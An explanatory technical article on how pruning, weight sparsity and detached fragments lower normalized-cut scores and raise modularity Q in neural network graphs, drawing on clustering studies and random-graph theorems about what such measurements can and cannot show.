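# How pruning, sparsity and dead units inflate the measured modularity of neural networks

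## How a neural network becomes a graph with a modularity score

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another. Engineers design software and machines to be modular, but a neural network gets its internal connections from training, and nobody assigns roles to its parts. Researchers want to know whether modules form anyway, because they could then study a trained network one module at a time. To find out, they can turn the network into a graph (a set of points, called vertices, joined by lines, called edges), run an algorithm that sorts the vertices into clusters, and compute a score for how cleanly the clusters separate.

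The modularity score depends only on the graph's edges. Removing edges can raise it, and so can the network's shape, whether or not any part of the network has its own function. These influences are confounds, meaning factors other than the quantity of interest that affect the measurement. If a network scores higher after losing most of its connections, it may have developed specialized parts, or it may just have fewer edges left between clusters. The score alone is not enough to determine which happened.

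### Units, weights and zeros

The simplest kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of layers of units. Each unit computes one number by multiplying every output of the previous layer by a weight, adding up the products and a constant called the bias, and passing the sum through a fixed function. This function is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, slide small grids of weights across the image. In these networks, the counterpart of a unit is a channel, which is the whole map of outputs that one set of grids produces.

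A trained network's sparsity is the fraction of its weights that are exactly zero. Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, usually in steps, while training continues and the remaining weights adjust. An L1 penalty adds a term to the training error proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. It pushes every nonzero weight toward zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so weights that do little to reduce the error reach zero. The related L2 penalty uses squared weights, and its push weakens as a weight shrinks. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) also notes that L1 can remove weights outright, while L2 mainly makes them smaller.

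### From weights to clusters

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, describe a measuring procedure that needs only a network's weights. Their standard MLP has 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image), four hidden layers of 256 units and 10 outputs. They trained it on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. They then pruned it over another 20 epochs, raising the sparsity from 50 to 90 percent. The pruned networks still classified about 98 percent of the MNIST test images correctly.

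Filan and colleagues represent every unit that has at least one nonzero weight as a vertex, including input pixels and outputs. Two units in adjacent layers share an edge if the weight between them is nonzero, and the edge's weight is the absolute value of that weight. The graph leaves out biases and the signs of weights, so strong suppression ties two units together as closely as strong excitation does. In a convolutional network, the vertices are channels, and an edge's weight is the sum of the absolute values in the grid of weights linking the two channels.

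Write Aᵢⱼ for the weight of the edge between units i and j, with Aᵢⱼ = 0 where there is none. The degree of a unit is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of a set of units X is the total of their degrees:

dᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

vol(X) = Σ dᵢ, summed over the units i in X

In an unweighted graph, a node's degree is the number of edges attached to it. In a weighted graph, it is the sum of those edges' weights. Newman's *Analysis of weighted networks* justifies this by treating an edge of weight 3 as three parallel edges of weight 1, so summing weights is the same as counting edges.

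A good division into clusters should cut little edge weight. Minimizing the cut alone works badly, though. As von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, explains, the cheapest cut often just snips a single vertex off the rest of the graph. The normalized cut, or n-cut, guards against this by dividing what leaves each cluster by the cluster's volume. With cut(X) for the total weight of the edges that have exactly one end in X, and k clusters X₁ to Xₖ:

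n-cut = cut(X₁)/vol(X₁) + cut(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + cut(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

A lower score means the network is more clusterable. Some papers put a factor of one half in front of the sum, so raw scores from different papers may differ by a factor of two for that reason alone.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so an exact answer is impractical for graphs of this size. Filan and colleagues therefore use spectral clustering, a standard approximation. It starts from the Laplacian, L = D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. The algorithm divides each row of L by the degree of its unit and computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every unit, so each unit gets k coordinates. A small eigenvalue means that strongly linked units receive similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then uses these coordinates to group the units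 into k clusters, each around a center. Filan and colleagues set k = 12 for their main results.

Von Luxburg stresses that the algorithm's partition is not guaranteed to be close to the best possible one. A published n-cut is the score of the partition the algorithm returned, and another partition of the same graph may well have a lower score.

The last step compares each trained MLP with 50 shuffled copies of itself. Filan and colleagues make each copy with a layer shuffle, which randomly rearranges all the entries of each weight matrix, including the zeros. Each layer keeps the same weights, and therefore the same sparsity, but loses any pattern in which neurons connect to which. They then cluster the copies in the same way and rank the trained network's n-cut among theirs. If it is lower than all 50, the one-sided p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02.

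### What the numbers mean

Filan and colleagues interpret the n-cut probabilistically. We split every edge in the middle, leaving each of its two units with a stub that carries the edge's full weight. We then pick one of the k clusters at random, and pick a stub from that cluster with probability proportional to its weight. The n-cut divided by k is the probability that this stub belongs to an edge leading out of the cluster.

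A graph without any structure gives the scale a reference point. In such a graph, the probability that a stub leads into a given cluster equals that cluster's share of the total volume. With twelve equal clusters, 11 in 12 stubs lead out of their cluster, so the n-cut is about 11. Clusters of unequal size give the same result, because the shares add up to one and the chances of leaving therefore add up to k − 1 for any k clusters drawn without regard to the edges. Filan and colleagues measured n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4 in untrained MLPs, which puts the average chance of leaving at 85 to 87 percent instead of 92.

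Even an untrained network scores below the structureless value of 11, because its edges run only between adjacent layers, which gives it some structure, and because the algorithm chooses clusters to suit the graph. The gap was wider, relative to the structureless value, in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the same work that used fewer clusters. With k = 4, the structureless value is 3, and the paper's untrained networks scored between 2.3 and 2.45.

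Other studies report the modularity score Q, which Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, defined for graphs of every kind. Q is the share of edge weight inside clusters minus the share one would expect from the degrees alone. With m for the total edge weight of the graph and in(X) for the weight of the edges that have both ends in X:

Q = Σᵢ [ in(Xᵢ)/m − (vol(Xᵢ)/2m)² ]

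A higher Q means a more modular division. A division no better than chance gives 0, the maximum is 1, and Newman and Girvan put the typical range for networks with real communities at about 0.3 to 0.7. They also warn that their algorithms always return some division, even of a random network. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) adds that the highest possible Q tends to grow with the size of the graph, and that random graphs can reach very high values through fluctuations alone. A Q of 0.35 therefore means little unless it is compared with the best Q of random graphs of the same size.

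For the n-cut, the layer shuffle is the baseline, which allows clusterability to be defined in two ways. Absolute clusterability is how low a network's own n-cut is, and relative clusterability is how far that n-cut lies below those of the shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues' five unpruned MNIST networks, trained without any penalty, had an average n-cut of 10.024, hardly below the untrained range, so they had almost no absolute clusterability. Yet their shuffles averaged 10.165 with a standard deviation of only 0.035, and all five networks scored below every one of their 50 shuffles. They therefore had a small but quite reliable amount of relative clusterability. When a paper reports that some treatment made its networks more modular, the main concern is the opposite case, in which the n-cut is low but the shuffles match it.

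### Graphs built from activations

A weight graph records which units could influence each other, while an activation graph records which units behave alike on actual data. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) built both in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. For the activation graph, they ran a set of images through the network, recorded each unit's sum before the ReLU, and joined every pair of units by an edge weighted by their squared rank correlation. They used the values before the ReLU because it maps all negative sums to zero, which discards how negative they were. The activation graph is much denser than a weight graph, since units in the same layer, or in layers far apart, can have an edge.

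Pruning does not directly delete edges from a graph of correlations between units, but the analysis can make the graph sparse. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), a study of language models, uses graphs of 4,096 units each, with correlations computed over 1,000 samples. It keeps only the 20 strongest edges per unit before looking for communities, so the sparsity of each graph results from a setting of the method. It finds between 6 and 87 communities per layer.

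A network's weight graph can have low modularity even when its correlation graph divides clearly into groups. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks (networks whose units feed back into one another) trained so that two preassigned groups of units share as little information as possible. The Q of the recurrent weights was only 0.088. But a community-detection algorithm, run on the correlation matrix without access to the group assignments, recovered them with an agreement score of 0.926, where 1 is a perfect match. The score for networks trained without that objective was 0.018.

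Neither graph measures function. Hod and colleagues call a network locally specialized to the extent that groups of its units perform comprehensible sub-tasks of the overall task, and this requires a separate test. Shi and colleagues study function without building a graph, by silencing individual weights and recording which of several trained tasks the network then performs worse on.

### A low score without specialization

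A calculation that comes from none of these papers gives an idea of how low the n-cut can go when no part of the network is specialized. It uses the MLP of Filan and colleagues, which has layers of 784, 256, 256, 256, 256 and 10 units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer and all weights set to 1. All units within a layer then have identical connections, so no group of them can have a function that another group of the same size in that layer lacks.

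Now divide this network into two clusters by depth. The front cluster holds the inputs and the first hidden layer, and the back cluster holds everything else. The edges between them are those from the first hidden layer to the second, 256 × 256 = 65,536 in number. The front cluster contains 784 × 256 = 200,704 edges, each of which adds 2 to its volume because both ends lie inside, and the cut edges add 1 each:

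vol(front) = 2 × 200,704 + 65,536 = 466,944

vol(back) = 2 × (65,536 + 65,536 + 2,560) + 65,536 = 332,800

n-cut = 65,536/466,944 + 65,536/332,800 ≈ 0.140 + 0.197 = 0.337

The structureless value for two clusters is 1, so 0.337 looks like strong modularity. The Q of the same division is 0.32, inside Newman and Girvan's typical range. Other ways to split the network in two do worse:

| Where the network is split | Volumes of the two clusters | Edge weight cut | n-cut |
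|---|---|---|---|
| After the inputs | 200,704 and 599,040 | 200,704 | 1.335 |
| After hidden layer 1 | 466,944 and 332,800 | 65,536 | 0.337 |
| After hidden layer 2 | 598,016 and 201,728 | 65,536 | 0.434 |
| After hidden layer 3 | 729,088 and 70,656 | 65,536 | 1.017 |
| After hidden layer 4 | 797,184 and 2,560 | 2,560 | 1.003 |
| Every layer in half, side by side | 399,872 and 399,872 | 199,936 | 1.000 |

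The last row divides the network into two side-by-side streams, each running from input to output, which is what people usually have in mind when they ask about modules. With equal weights, this division scores 1, and 50 percent of the edge weight crosses between the streams. That share would have to fall below 17 percent for two equally large streams to score lower than the depth split.

The front and back of a network do different work, but that is true of any layered network, and the 0.337 follows entirely from the layer sizes the designer picked.

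Filan and colleagues ran their procedure with two clusters (k = 2) on ten pruned networks per condition, this time comparing each network with 320 shuffles. The MNIST networks averaged 0.333 and their shuffles 0.330. With dropout, a training method that randomly turns off units, the averages were 0.332 and 0.323. On Fashion-MNIST they were 0.319 and 0.313 without dropout, and 0.312 and 0.312 with it. None of the 40 networks scored below all of its shuffles, although nearly all did with 4, 7 or 10 clusters.

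The depth split is a likely explanation. Its n-cut depends only on the total absolute weight in each matrix. A layer shuffle moves weights around within a matrix without changing the total, so the split has the same n-cut in a trained network as in all its shuffles. Pruning hardly changes it either. If every layer loses the same share of its weight, the cut and the volumes shrink in proportion and their ratios stay the same. If the algorithm returns something close to this split, we would expect the low scores and lack of advantage over the shuffles that Filan and colleagues found. The near match between 0.337 and 0.333 is weaker evidence, because the average size of a weight in a real network differs from layer to layer.

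This remains an inference, since the published results for k = 2 give scores but don't list the units in each cluster. It also fits less well with the networks in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* that were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With two clusters, 9 out of 10 of these networks scored below all their shuffles, with or without dropout. The margins were small (0.306 against 0.313 without dropout), but an exact depth split would have left no margin, so the clustering must have placed at least some units differently from a depth split.

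Filan and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold for any number of clusters that is not too small. That seems right as far as depth is concerned. A six-layer network has too few layers to fill twelve clusters, so with k = 12 the algorithm must also divide units within layers. Another remedy is to remove depth from the comparison. Hod and colleagues split their clusters by layer before testing them, and Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, cluster each layer separately by the similarity of its units' absolute incoming weights. Zeros still affect this second method, because two units whose nonzero weights come from different inputs have a similarity of exactly zero, whatever they compute.

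## Why removing connections raises the score even in a random network

Pruning hardly changes the n-cut of the depth split, but it affects the score through the search for the best partition. A clustering algorithm in effect compares a huge number of ways to divide the units and keeps one of the best. When each unit has few edges, some of those divisions cut far fewer edges than average by chance. Mathematicians have worked out the size of this effect, mostly for random graphs, in which vertices are connected at random. They define a graph's Q as the highest value that any division of it reaches.

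### Luck and the number of partitions

Suppose a unit has d edges, and we divide the other units into two halves at random. On average d/2 of the edges lead to each half, with a standard deviation of √d/2. For a unit with 400 edges, the typical deviation is 10 from an average of 200, or 5 percent. For a unit with 4 edges, it is 1 from an average of 2, or 50 percent. An algorithm that puts each unit in the half where it has more neighbors therefore cuts far fewer edges than a random split in a sparse graph, but only slightly fewer in a dense one. The relative reduction in cut edges shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

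Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied this in Erdős–Rényi graphs, where every pair of vertices has the same probability p of sharing an edge. They assumed that the best partition consists of equal modules and calculated the average number of partitions with a given number of internal edges in a random graph. Partitions with more internal edges are rarer, so the best partition that typically exists has the number of internal edges at which this average falls to one.

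Their worked example has 200 vertices and p = 0.02, so the average vertex has about 4 edges. In a random division into seven modules, each module contains about 8 edges, while in the best division each contains about 36. The best division therefore puts 252 of roughly 400 edges, or 63 percent, inside modules, compared with the one seventh, or 14 percent, expected from the degrees alone. The difference is a Q of 0.49, which is well inside Newman and Girvan's typical range even though this graph has no communities.

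Guimerà and colleagues found similar results in scale-free networks, where a few vertices have far more edges than the rest. They objected to an inference common at the time, that a large Q in a biological network must mean evolution had favored modules, because it assumed that random graphs have a low Q. They recommended comparing every network with a random graph.

A random partition of the original graph is far too weak a baseline. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) point out in *Modularity and random graphs* that random partitions of any fixed graph have an average Q below zero, so nearly any partition an algorithm finds will look significant by comparison.

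### The square-root law

Guimerà and colleagues estimated that the Q of a large random graph falls as the mean degree to the power −2/3. Reichardt and Bornholdt (2006), in *When are networks truly modular?*, predicted a slower decline. They assumed that the best partition has parts of equal size, and took an estimate of the smallest possible number of edges between the parts from the physics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. For n vertices, their prediction is:

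Q ≈ 0.97 √((1 − p)/(np))

Here np is approximately the mean degree, and 1 − p is close to 1 when the graph is sparse. For the graph with 200 vertices the formula gives 0.48, close to the 0.49 above. But neither group had a proof.

McDiarmid and Skerman (2019), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, proved that the square root is right and refuted the exponent of −2/3. For every p between 1/n and 0.99, Q lies between a/√(np) and b/√(np), where a and b are constants, with a probability that approaches 1 as the graph grows. When the mean degree is below about 1, Q approaches 1 because the graph consists mostly of small disconnected pieces.

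The lower bound comes from an algorithm called Swap, a careful version of the majority rule described above. Swap starts with two arbitrary halves, keeps a third of each half fixed, and pairs up the remaining vertices across the divide. For each pair, it counts only the edges to the fixed vertices and exchanges the two if that puts more of these edges inside the halves. Fixing some vertices matters for the proof because each exchange would otherwise change the counts for all later ones. For the upper bound, McDiarmid and Skerman used the eigenvalues of a normalized version of the Laplacian. Q can't exceed the largest distance between 1 and any of these eigenvalues except the smallest, and in random graphs that distance also shrinks as 1/√d.

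The constant b in this proof was huge. Rybarczyk and Sulkowska (2025), in *New bounds on the modularity of G(n, p)*, replaced it with a usable one. They showed that Q is at most about 2.91/√d for sparse random graphs with a mean degree d above 16.17, and at least about 0.76/√d when d is large.

### Mean degree is enough

All this still leaves open whether the high Q depends on accidents in the wiring. If it did, somebody could build a sparse comparison network with a Q near zero by spreading the edges very evenly. Agdur, Kamčev and Skerman (2023), in *Universal lower bound for community structure of sparse graphs*, ruled this out for a broad class of graphs. Their theorem concerns any graph, random or not, with n vertices and mean degree d of at least 1. It has three further conditions:

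- For some C > 1 and γ > 0, the vertices with a degree below C·d hold at least a share (1 + γ)/2 of the total volume, which is more than half.
- The largest degree is small compared with n.
- The tenth power of d is small compared with n.

Then, up to a factor that approaches 1 as n grows:

Q ≥ 0.26γ/√(C·d)

The proof adapts a method of Noga Alon's in which the partition is random rather than the graph. Vertices of similar degree are paired, and a coin toss decides which member of each pair goes to which half. A pair keeps this placement if swapping its members would leave both with more neighbors in the opposite half. Otherwise, the coin is tossed again for that pair. With positive probability, the resulting partition cuts fewer than half of the edges, by a margin of order √d per vertex. The proof treats high-degree vertices separately, distributing them at random.

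So a small mean degree is enough to raise modularity (Q), provided the degrees are well behaved, even without random fluctuation in the edges. Agdur and colleagues conclude that random graphs have, in a sense, the lowest Q achievable for their degrees. Anyone measuring a sparse neural network therefore can't expect a baseline near zero, however carefully they wire the comparison network.

The first condition excludes graphs in which a small minority of vertices holds half the volume. Such graphs can have a Q of exactly zero at any mean degree. An example is a graph whose only edges connect each of a few hubs to all of the many remaining vertices.

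Similar results hold for other kinds of random graph. In preferential attachment graphs, each new vertex brings h edges and tends to attach them to vertices that already have many. Earlier work had shown that Q is at least of order 1/√h in these graphs. Rybarczyk and Sulkowska's *Modularity of preferential attachment graphs* (2025) proves an upper bound of order √(ln h)/√h, leaving a small gap between the two bounds. Random regular graphs, where all vertices have the same degree r, also follow the square-root law, with Q between 0.76/√r and 2/√r for large r, according to McDiarmid and Skerman's survey.

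Some random graph models have much higher modularity than the minimum their degrees imply. Q can approach 1 when vertices have positions in space and only nearby ones share edges. In random intersection graphs, vertices share an edge if they have an attribute in common, and *Modularity of random intersection graphs* (Rybarczyk, 2025) links Q closely to the groups of vertices that share an attribute. The square-root law is therefore a lower bound for sparse graphs, and many kinds of structure can raise Q above it.

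### A dense layer has a Q of zero

Two layers with every unit of one connected to every unit of the other form a complete bipartite graph. If all the weights are equal, its Q is exactly zero. McDiarmid and Skerman (2023), in *On graphs with modularity zero or near-zero*, give a formula that makes the reason plain. Put a fraction σ of the first layer and a fraction τ of the second layer into one cluster, and everything else into another. The score of this division is:

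Q = −½(σ − τ)²

If each unit in the second layer has the same share of its edges going to any given group in the first, no division into two clusters has a positive score. This implies that no division into more clusters does either, so the search cannot find a division with a positive score.

Deleting a single edge makes Q positive as long as both layers have at least two units, but the increase is tiny. McDiarmid and Skerman also show that deleting a share s of any graph's edges changes Q by less than 2s. For a layer with 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights, the first deletion can therefore raise Q by at most about 0.00003. For a deletion of 90 percent, the bound is 1.8, which is too large to be useful.

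A direct calculation, which is not from any of these papers, fills that gap. Take two layers of 256 units and draw the absolute weights between them independently at random, so that the weights have no structure. Split the first layer into two fixed halves of 128, and assign each unit in the second layer to the half from which it receives more weight. Let μ be the mean of the absolute weights, including zeros, and σ their standard deviation.

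For each unit in the second layer, the difference between the weight from one half and the weight from the other has a standard deviation of σ√256. Its average size is about 0.80 times that, and half of the difference is the unit's gain over an even split. Dividing by the unit's total weight, 256μ, gives the share of edge weight inside clusters beyond the expected one half:

Q ≈ 0.40 × (σ/μ)/√256 ≈ 0.025 × σ/μ

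Only the relative spread of the weights, σ/μ, matters here. In an unweighted random graph where each edge is present with probability p, the relative spread is √((1 − p)/p), so Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula has the same form, with 0.97 in place of 0.40. Their constant is higher because they consider the best partition, while the calculation uses a single pass of a simple rule.

| Absolute weights in the layer | σ/μ | Q from one pass |
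|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0 | 0 |
| From a normal distribution, none removed | 0.76 | 0.019 |
| 10 percent equal to 1, the rest equal to 0.01 | 2.72 | 0.068 |
| All equal, then a random 90 percent set to zero | 3.00 | 0.075 |
| From a normal distribution, smallest 90 percent set to zero | 3.05 | 0.076 |
| From a normal distribution, a random 90 percent set to zero | 3.84 | 0.096 |

The third row shows that near-zero weights act like missing edges. Q and n-cut add up edge weights, so setting an edge with a weight of 0.01 to zero barely changes the cut or the volumes. A layer with no zeros scores 0.068, nearly as high as the 0.075 of a layer with 90 percent sparsity. An L1 penalty can therefore raise the score well before it produces any exact zeros, and a network's reported sparsity may understate how sparse its graph effectively is.

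Under these assumptions, magnitude pruning raises Q about fourfold, from 0.019 to 0.076. Random pruning raises it somewhat more, because it leaves a mixture of large and small weights, whereas magnitude pruning leaves only fairly large ones. The weights of a trained layer are neither independent nor exactly normal, so the table shows how much sparsity alone can raise Q without training.

### Deleting edges at random

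The theorems closest to random pruning are in McDiarmid and Skerman (2021), *Modularity and edge sampling*. They start from an arbitrary graph, keep each edge independently with probability p, and compare the Q of the thinned graph with that of the original. For any tolerance ε there are two thresholds, which depend only on ε:

- If the expected number of surviving edges exceeds the first threshold, the thinned graph's Q is higher than the original Q minus ε, with probability at least 1 − ε.
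- If the expected number of surviving edges per vertex exceeds the second threshold, the thinned graph's Q is within ε of the original in both directions, again with probability at least 1 − ε.

The second condition is much harder to meet because the number of edges it requires grows with the number of vertices. A large graph can easily meet the first condition without meeting the second. In such a graph, deleting edges at random can raise Q but cannot lower it by much.

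The complete graph, in which every pair of vertices shares an edge, is the standard example. Its Q is zero, and thinning turns it into an Erdős–Rényi graph, whose Q is of order 1/√d, where d is the mean degree. With the constant of 0.76 in front of 1/√d, thinning a large complete graph to a mean degree of 44 raises Q from zero to at least about 0.11. Any guarantee that holds for all graphs must therefore have a tolerance at least that large at this mean degree.

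A graph with real groups can keep nearly the same score as edges are removed. Suppose a graph consists of two equally large groups, and edges within groups are three times as likely as edges between them. McDiarmid and Skerman's survey gives a formula for such graphs, which puts Q close to 0.25 at any density, provided the mean degree is large. Thinning the graph from a mean degree of 4,000 to 400 therefore leaves its groups and its score nearly unchanged. The same thinning raises the Q of a random graph without groups from about 0.015 to 0.05, by Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula. At a mean degree of 15, the random graph also reaches 0.25, so that score is no longer a sign of groups.

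*Modularity and edge sampling* extends both theorems to weighted graphs whose weights stay below a fixed limit, which helps with neural networks, but the theorems still require random deletion. They therefore don't cover magnitude pruning, which selects edges by size and lets the surviving weights adjust as training continues. If training has made the weights within groups larger than those between groups, magnitude pruning deletes mostly edges between groups and raises Q by exposing existing structure. A higher score after pruning could therefore reflect either that structure or the effect of having fewer edges.

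### The numbers for a pruned MLP

The MLP of Filan and colleagues has 399,872 weights and 1,818 units. Each weight is an edge between two units, so the mean degree before pruning is 2 × 399,872/1,818 ≈ 440. Pruning 90 percent of the weights reduces it to 44. By the square-root law, the Q of a random graph would rise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Reichardt and Bornholdt's full formula, which accounts for the unpruned network having almost a quarter of all possible edges, gives a Q of 0.040 before pruning and 0.144 after, an increase by a factor of 3.6.

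These figures describe random graphs with as many vertices and edges as the MLP, but the MLP itself can't behave this way. Splitting it by depth alone gives a Q of 0.32 when all weights are equal. Multiplying that by 3.2 would give 1.02, and Q cannot exceed 1. The connections between layers already put the network far above the floor for random graphs, so a higher floor need not raise the network's best Q. Pruning adds a gain from dividing units within layers, which gives no gain in the dense network with equal weights.

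The theorem of Agdur and colleagues doesn't strictly apply either, because the pruned network has too few nodes for its mean degree. The mean degree is 44, and 44¹⁰ is about 3 × 10¹⁶, far more than the network's 1,818 nodes. The network does meet the volume condition. Units in the first hidden layer have the largest degrees, with 784 + 256 = 1,040 edges before pruning and about 104 after, or 2.4 times the mean. With C slightly above 2.4, all of the volume counts and γ is 1. Even if the theorem did apply, it would guarantee a Q of only about 0.025 for the pruned network.

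The theorems differ from the measurements in more general ways. Most treat edges as present or absent, while the weights in a trained network vary in size. They also concern very large graphs and the best possible partition. Spectral clustering may not find that partition, so a rise in the best possible score doesn't guarantee an equal rise in the published score.

Fixing the number of clusters is less of a problem for Q. McDiarmid and Skerman's survey reports Dinh and Thai's result that some partition with at most k clusters always reaches at least 1 − 1/k of the best Q, or about 92 percent for twelve clusters.

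Filan and colleagues measured n-cut, however, and none of the theorems is about n-cut. The two scores are linked when all k clusters have the same volume, because the definitions then give:

n-cut = k − 1 − kQ

This lets us convert some of the results into n-cuts. Rybarczyk and Sulkowska use a formula for the fewest edges that must be cut to divide a large random graph into two equal halves. It implies that the best n-cut is about 1 − 1.53/√d, which falls from 0.93 at a mean degree of 440 to 0.77 at 44. For twelve clusters, McDiarmid and Skerman's survey gives a lower bound on Q of about 0.61/√d, so the best n-cut is at most 11 − 7.3/√d. This bound falls from 10.65 at a mean degree of 440 to 9.9 at 44.

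When the n-cut falls from 10.65 to 9.9, its distance below the structureless value of 11 grows by a factor of 3.2, from 0.35 to 1.1. These graphs have no layers or weights, so the figures are not predictions for the MLP, but they show that sparsity alone can move a twelve-cluster n-cut by several tenths. The shuffled copies of a pruned network are just as sparse as the network itself, so sparsity lowers their n-cut too.

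## How small disconnected pieces lower the normalized cut

Pruning can also cut a few units off from the rest of the network. These detached groups lower the n-cut far more than you'd expect from their size. Comparing the network with layer-shuffled copies does little to correct for this, because the copies usually don't contain the same detached groups.

### Fragments that cost nothing

A cluster with no outgoing edges has a cut of zero, so it contributes zero to the n-cut even if it consists of only two units joined by a single edge.

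Suppose a graph consists of a large structureless bulk and three detached pairs of units. Without the pairs, the bulk would have an n-cut of about 11 when split into twelve clusters. If the algorithm gives each pair its own cluster, nine clusters remain for the bulk, and its n-cut falls to about 8. The pairs add nothing, so the total is also about 8, although the bulk has not changed. Each further fragment lowers the n-cut by another 1, and with eleven fragments in all it is exactly zero.

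In a trained network the reduction per fragment is a little smaller. The pruned MNIST networks of Filan and colleagues had an average normalized cut of 7.137 with ten clusters and 8.880 with twelve, so each additional cluster raised it by about 0.87. A fragment that took up one of the twelve clusters would lower the normalized cut by about that much. The normalized cut of their unpruned MNIST networks was only 0.14 below the average of their shuffles.

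### Why spectral clustering finds fragments first

A low score for fragments would matter less if the algorithm rarely found them, but spectral clustering finds them before anything else. The reason lies in the Laplacian L. For any assignment of numbers fᵢ to the units:

fᵀLf = Σ Aᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)², summed over all edges

This sum is zero only if every edge joins two units with the same number. All units in a connected component must then have the same number. A connected component is a set of units linked to one another by paths but not linked to the rest of the graph. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of components, as von Luxburg shows. This remains true after dividing each row by the unit's degree, as Filan and colleagues do.

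No eigenvalue is negative, so the zeros come first. In the example with three detached pairs, the graph has four components, and the first four of the twelve eigenvectors show only which component a unit belongs to. The software may return arbitrary mixtures of these four eigenvectors, but these are still constant within each component. Filan and colleagues used the software library scikit-learn, whose documentation for *sklearn.manifold.spectral_embedding* warns that the first eigenvectors of a graph with many components will simply uncover those components.

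The k-means step then favors small fragments over divisions of the bulk, as a rough calculation (not from these sources) shows. With the usual scaling, the squared entries of each eigenvector, multiplied by the units' degrees, add up to 1. A component X with volume vol(X) therefore has entries of 1/√vol(X) in its own eigenvector. K-means minimizes the total squared distance between units and their cluster centers. Leaving a fragment X in the same cluster as the bulk adds about |X|/vol(X) to this total, where |X| is the number of units in the fragment. This equals 1 divided by the fragment's mean degree, so it is 1 for a detached pair in an unweighted graph. Ignoring an eigenvector that divides a bulk with a mean degree of 44 adds only about 1/44, so separating the pair reduces the total about 44 times as much as dividing the bulk.

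Von Luxburg notes that if the graph has more components than the requested number of clusters, spectral clustering trivially returns components as clusters. Some clusters must then contain several disconnected components, and the n-cut is still zero.

### Q hardly registers them

Detached fragments affect the modularity score Q very differently. If a fragment holds a share v of the graph's total volume, it also holds a share v of the total edge weight, because all its edges lie inside it. The share expected from the degrees is v², so the fragment adds v − v² to Q.

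After 90 percent pruning, Filan and colleagues' MLP has about 40,000 edges. A detached pair joined by one edge of average weight holds 0.000025 of the graph's volume, so three such pairs add less than 0.0001 to Q, but they lower the n-cut by nearly 3. Fragments change Q noticeably only when they hold a substantial part of the volume, as in very sparse graphs that break up almost entirely.

The formula that converts Q into n-cut, k − 1 − kQ, fails here because it requires clusters of equal volume. With three detached pairs and a structureless bulk, Q is close to zero and the formula gives 11, but the actual n-cut is 8. Computing both scores for the same partition takes little work, and an n-cut far below the formula's value suggests that some of the clusters are tiny.

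### Pieces that hang by one edge

A piece doesn't have to be completely detached to have this effect. Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, analyze small trees at the edge of an unweighted graph. They call a set of vertices g-dangling if it meets three conditions:

- It contains exactly g vertices.
- Exactly g − 1 edges run between these vertices, and they form no cycles.
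- Exactly one edge connects the set to the rest of the graph.

Each internal edge adds 2 to the set's volume and the connecting edge adds 1, so the volume is 2(g − 1) + 1 = 2g − 1. The set's conductance, which is its cut divided by its volume, is therefore 1/(2g − 1), and the set adds this amount to the n-cut. A single vertex hanging by one edge contributes 1, the maximum possible, but a dangling pair contributes 1/3 and a dangling set of six contributes 1/11.

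Splitting off such a set can easily give a lower n-cut than separating genuine groups. In the earlier example of two equal groups, with edges three times as likely within groups as between them, each group has a conductance of about 1/4, so the correct division has an n-cut of about 0.5. A dangling set of three vertices has a conductance of 1/5, and splitting it off gives an n-cut of about 0.2.

Zhang and Rohe prove that some sparse random graphs contain many dangling sets. In their model, each pair of the N vertices is joined independently with its own probability. They assume that every probability exceeds (1 + ε)/N for some ε > 0, and that a fixed share of the vertices are peripheral, meaning that none of their edge probabilities exceeds b/N for some constant b. Under these assumptions, the expected number of g-dangling sets grows in proportion to N for any fixed g.

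The proof multiplies the number of ways to choose g peripheral vertices, which grows like Nᵍ, by three probabilities. The probability that g given vertices have exactly g − 1 edges among them shrinks like 1/Nᵍ⁻¹. The probability that those edges form a tree and the probability that exactly one edge leads out of the set both stay above a positive constant, so the product grows like N.

The number of dangling pairs in an Erdős–Rényi graph can be very small even though it is proportional to N. With mean degree d, the expected number is about N·d²·e⁻²ᵈ. For every 1,000 vertices, that is 73 pairs at a mean degree of 2, about 5 at a mean degree of 4, and 0.0002 at a mean degree of 10. At the pruned MLP's mean degree of 44, there would be practically none. If such a network has fragments, the likely cause is uneven pruning, which removes nearly all the weights from some units and leaves others with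 many.

Leskovec, Lang and colleagues (2008) likewise note in *Community Structure in Large Networks* that sufficiently dense random graphs lack these small pieces with few edges to the rest. But they found such pieces in most of the more than 100 large social and information networks they studied. The set with the lowest conductance typically had around 100 vertices or fewer and was connected to the rest of the network by a single edge. These pieces were larger and denser than in random graphs with the same degrees, so they were not all noise. However, the researchers could often lower the conductance further by combining unrelated, disconnected pieces, which have no intuitive meaning as a community.

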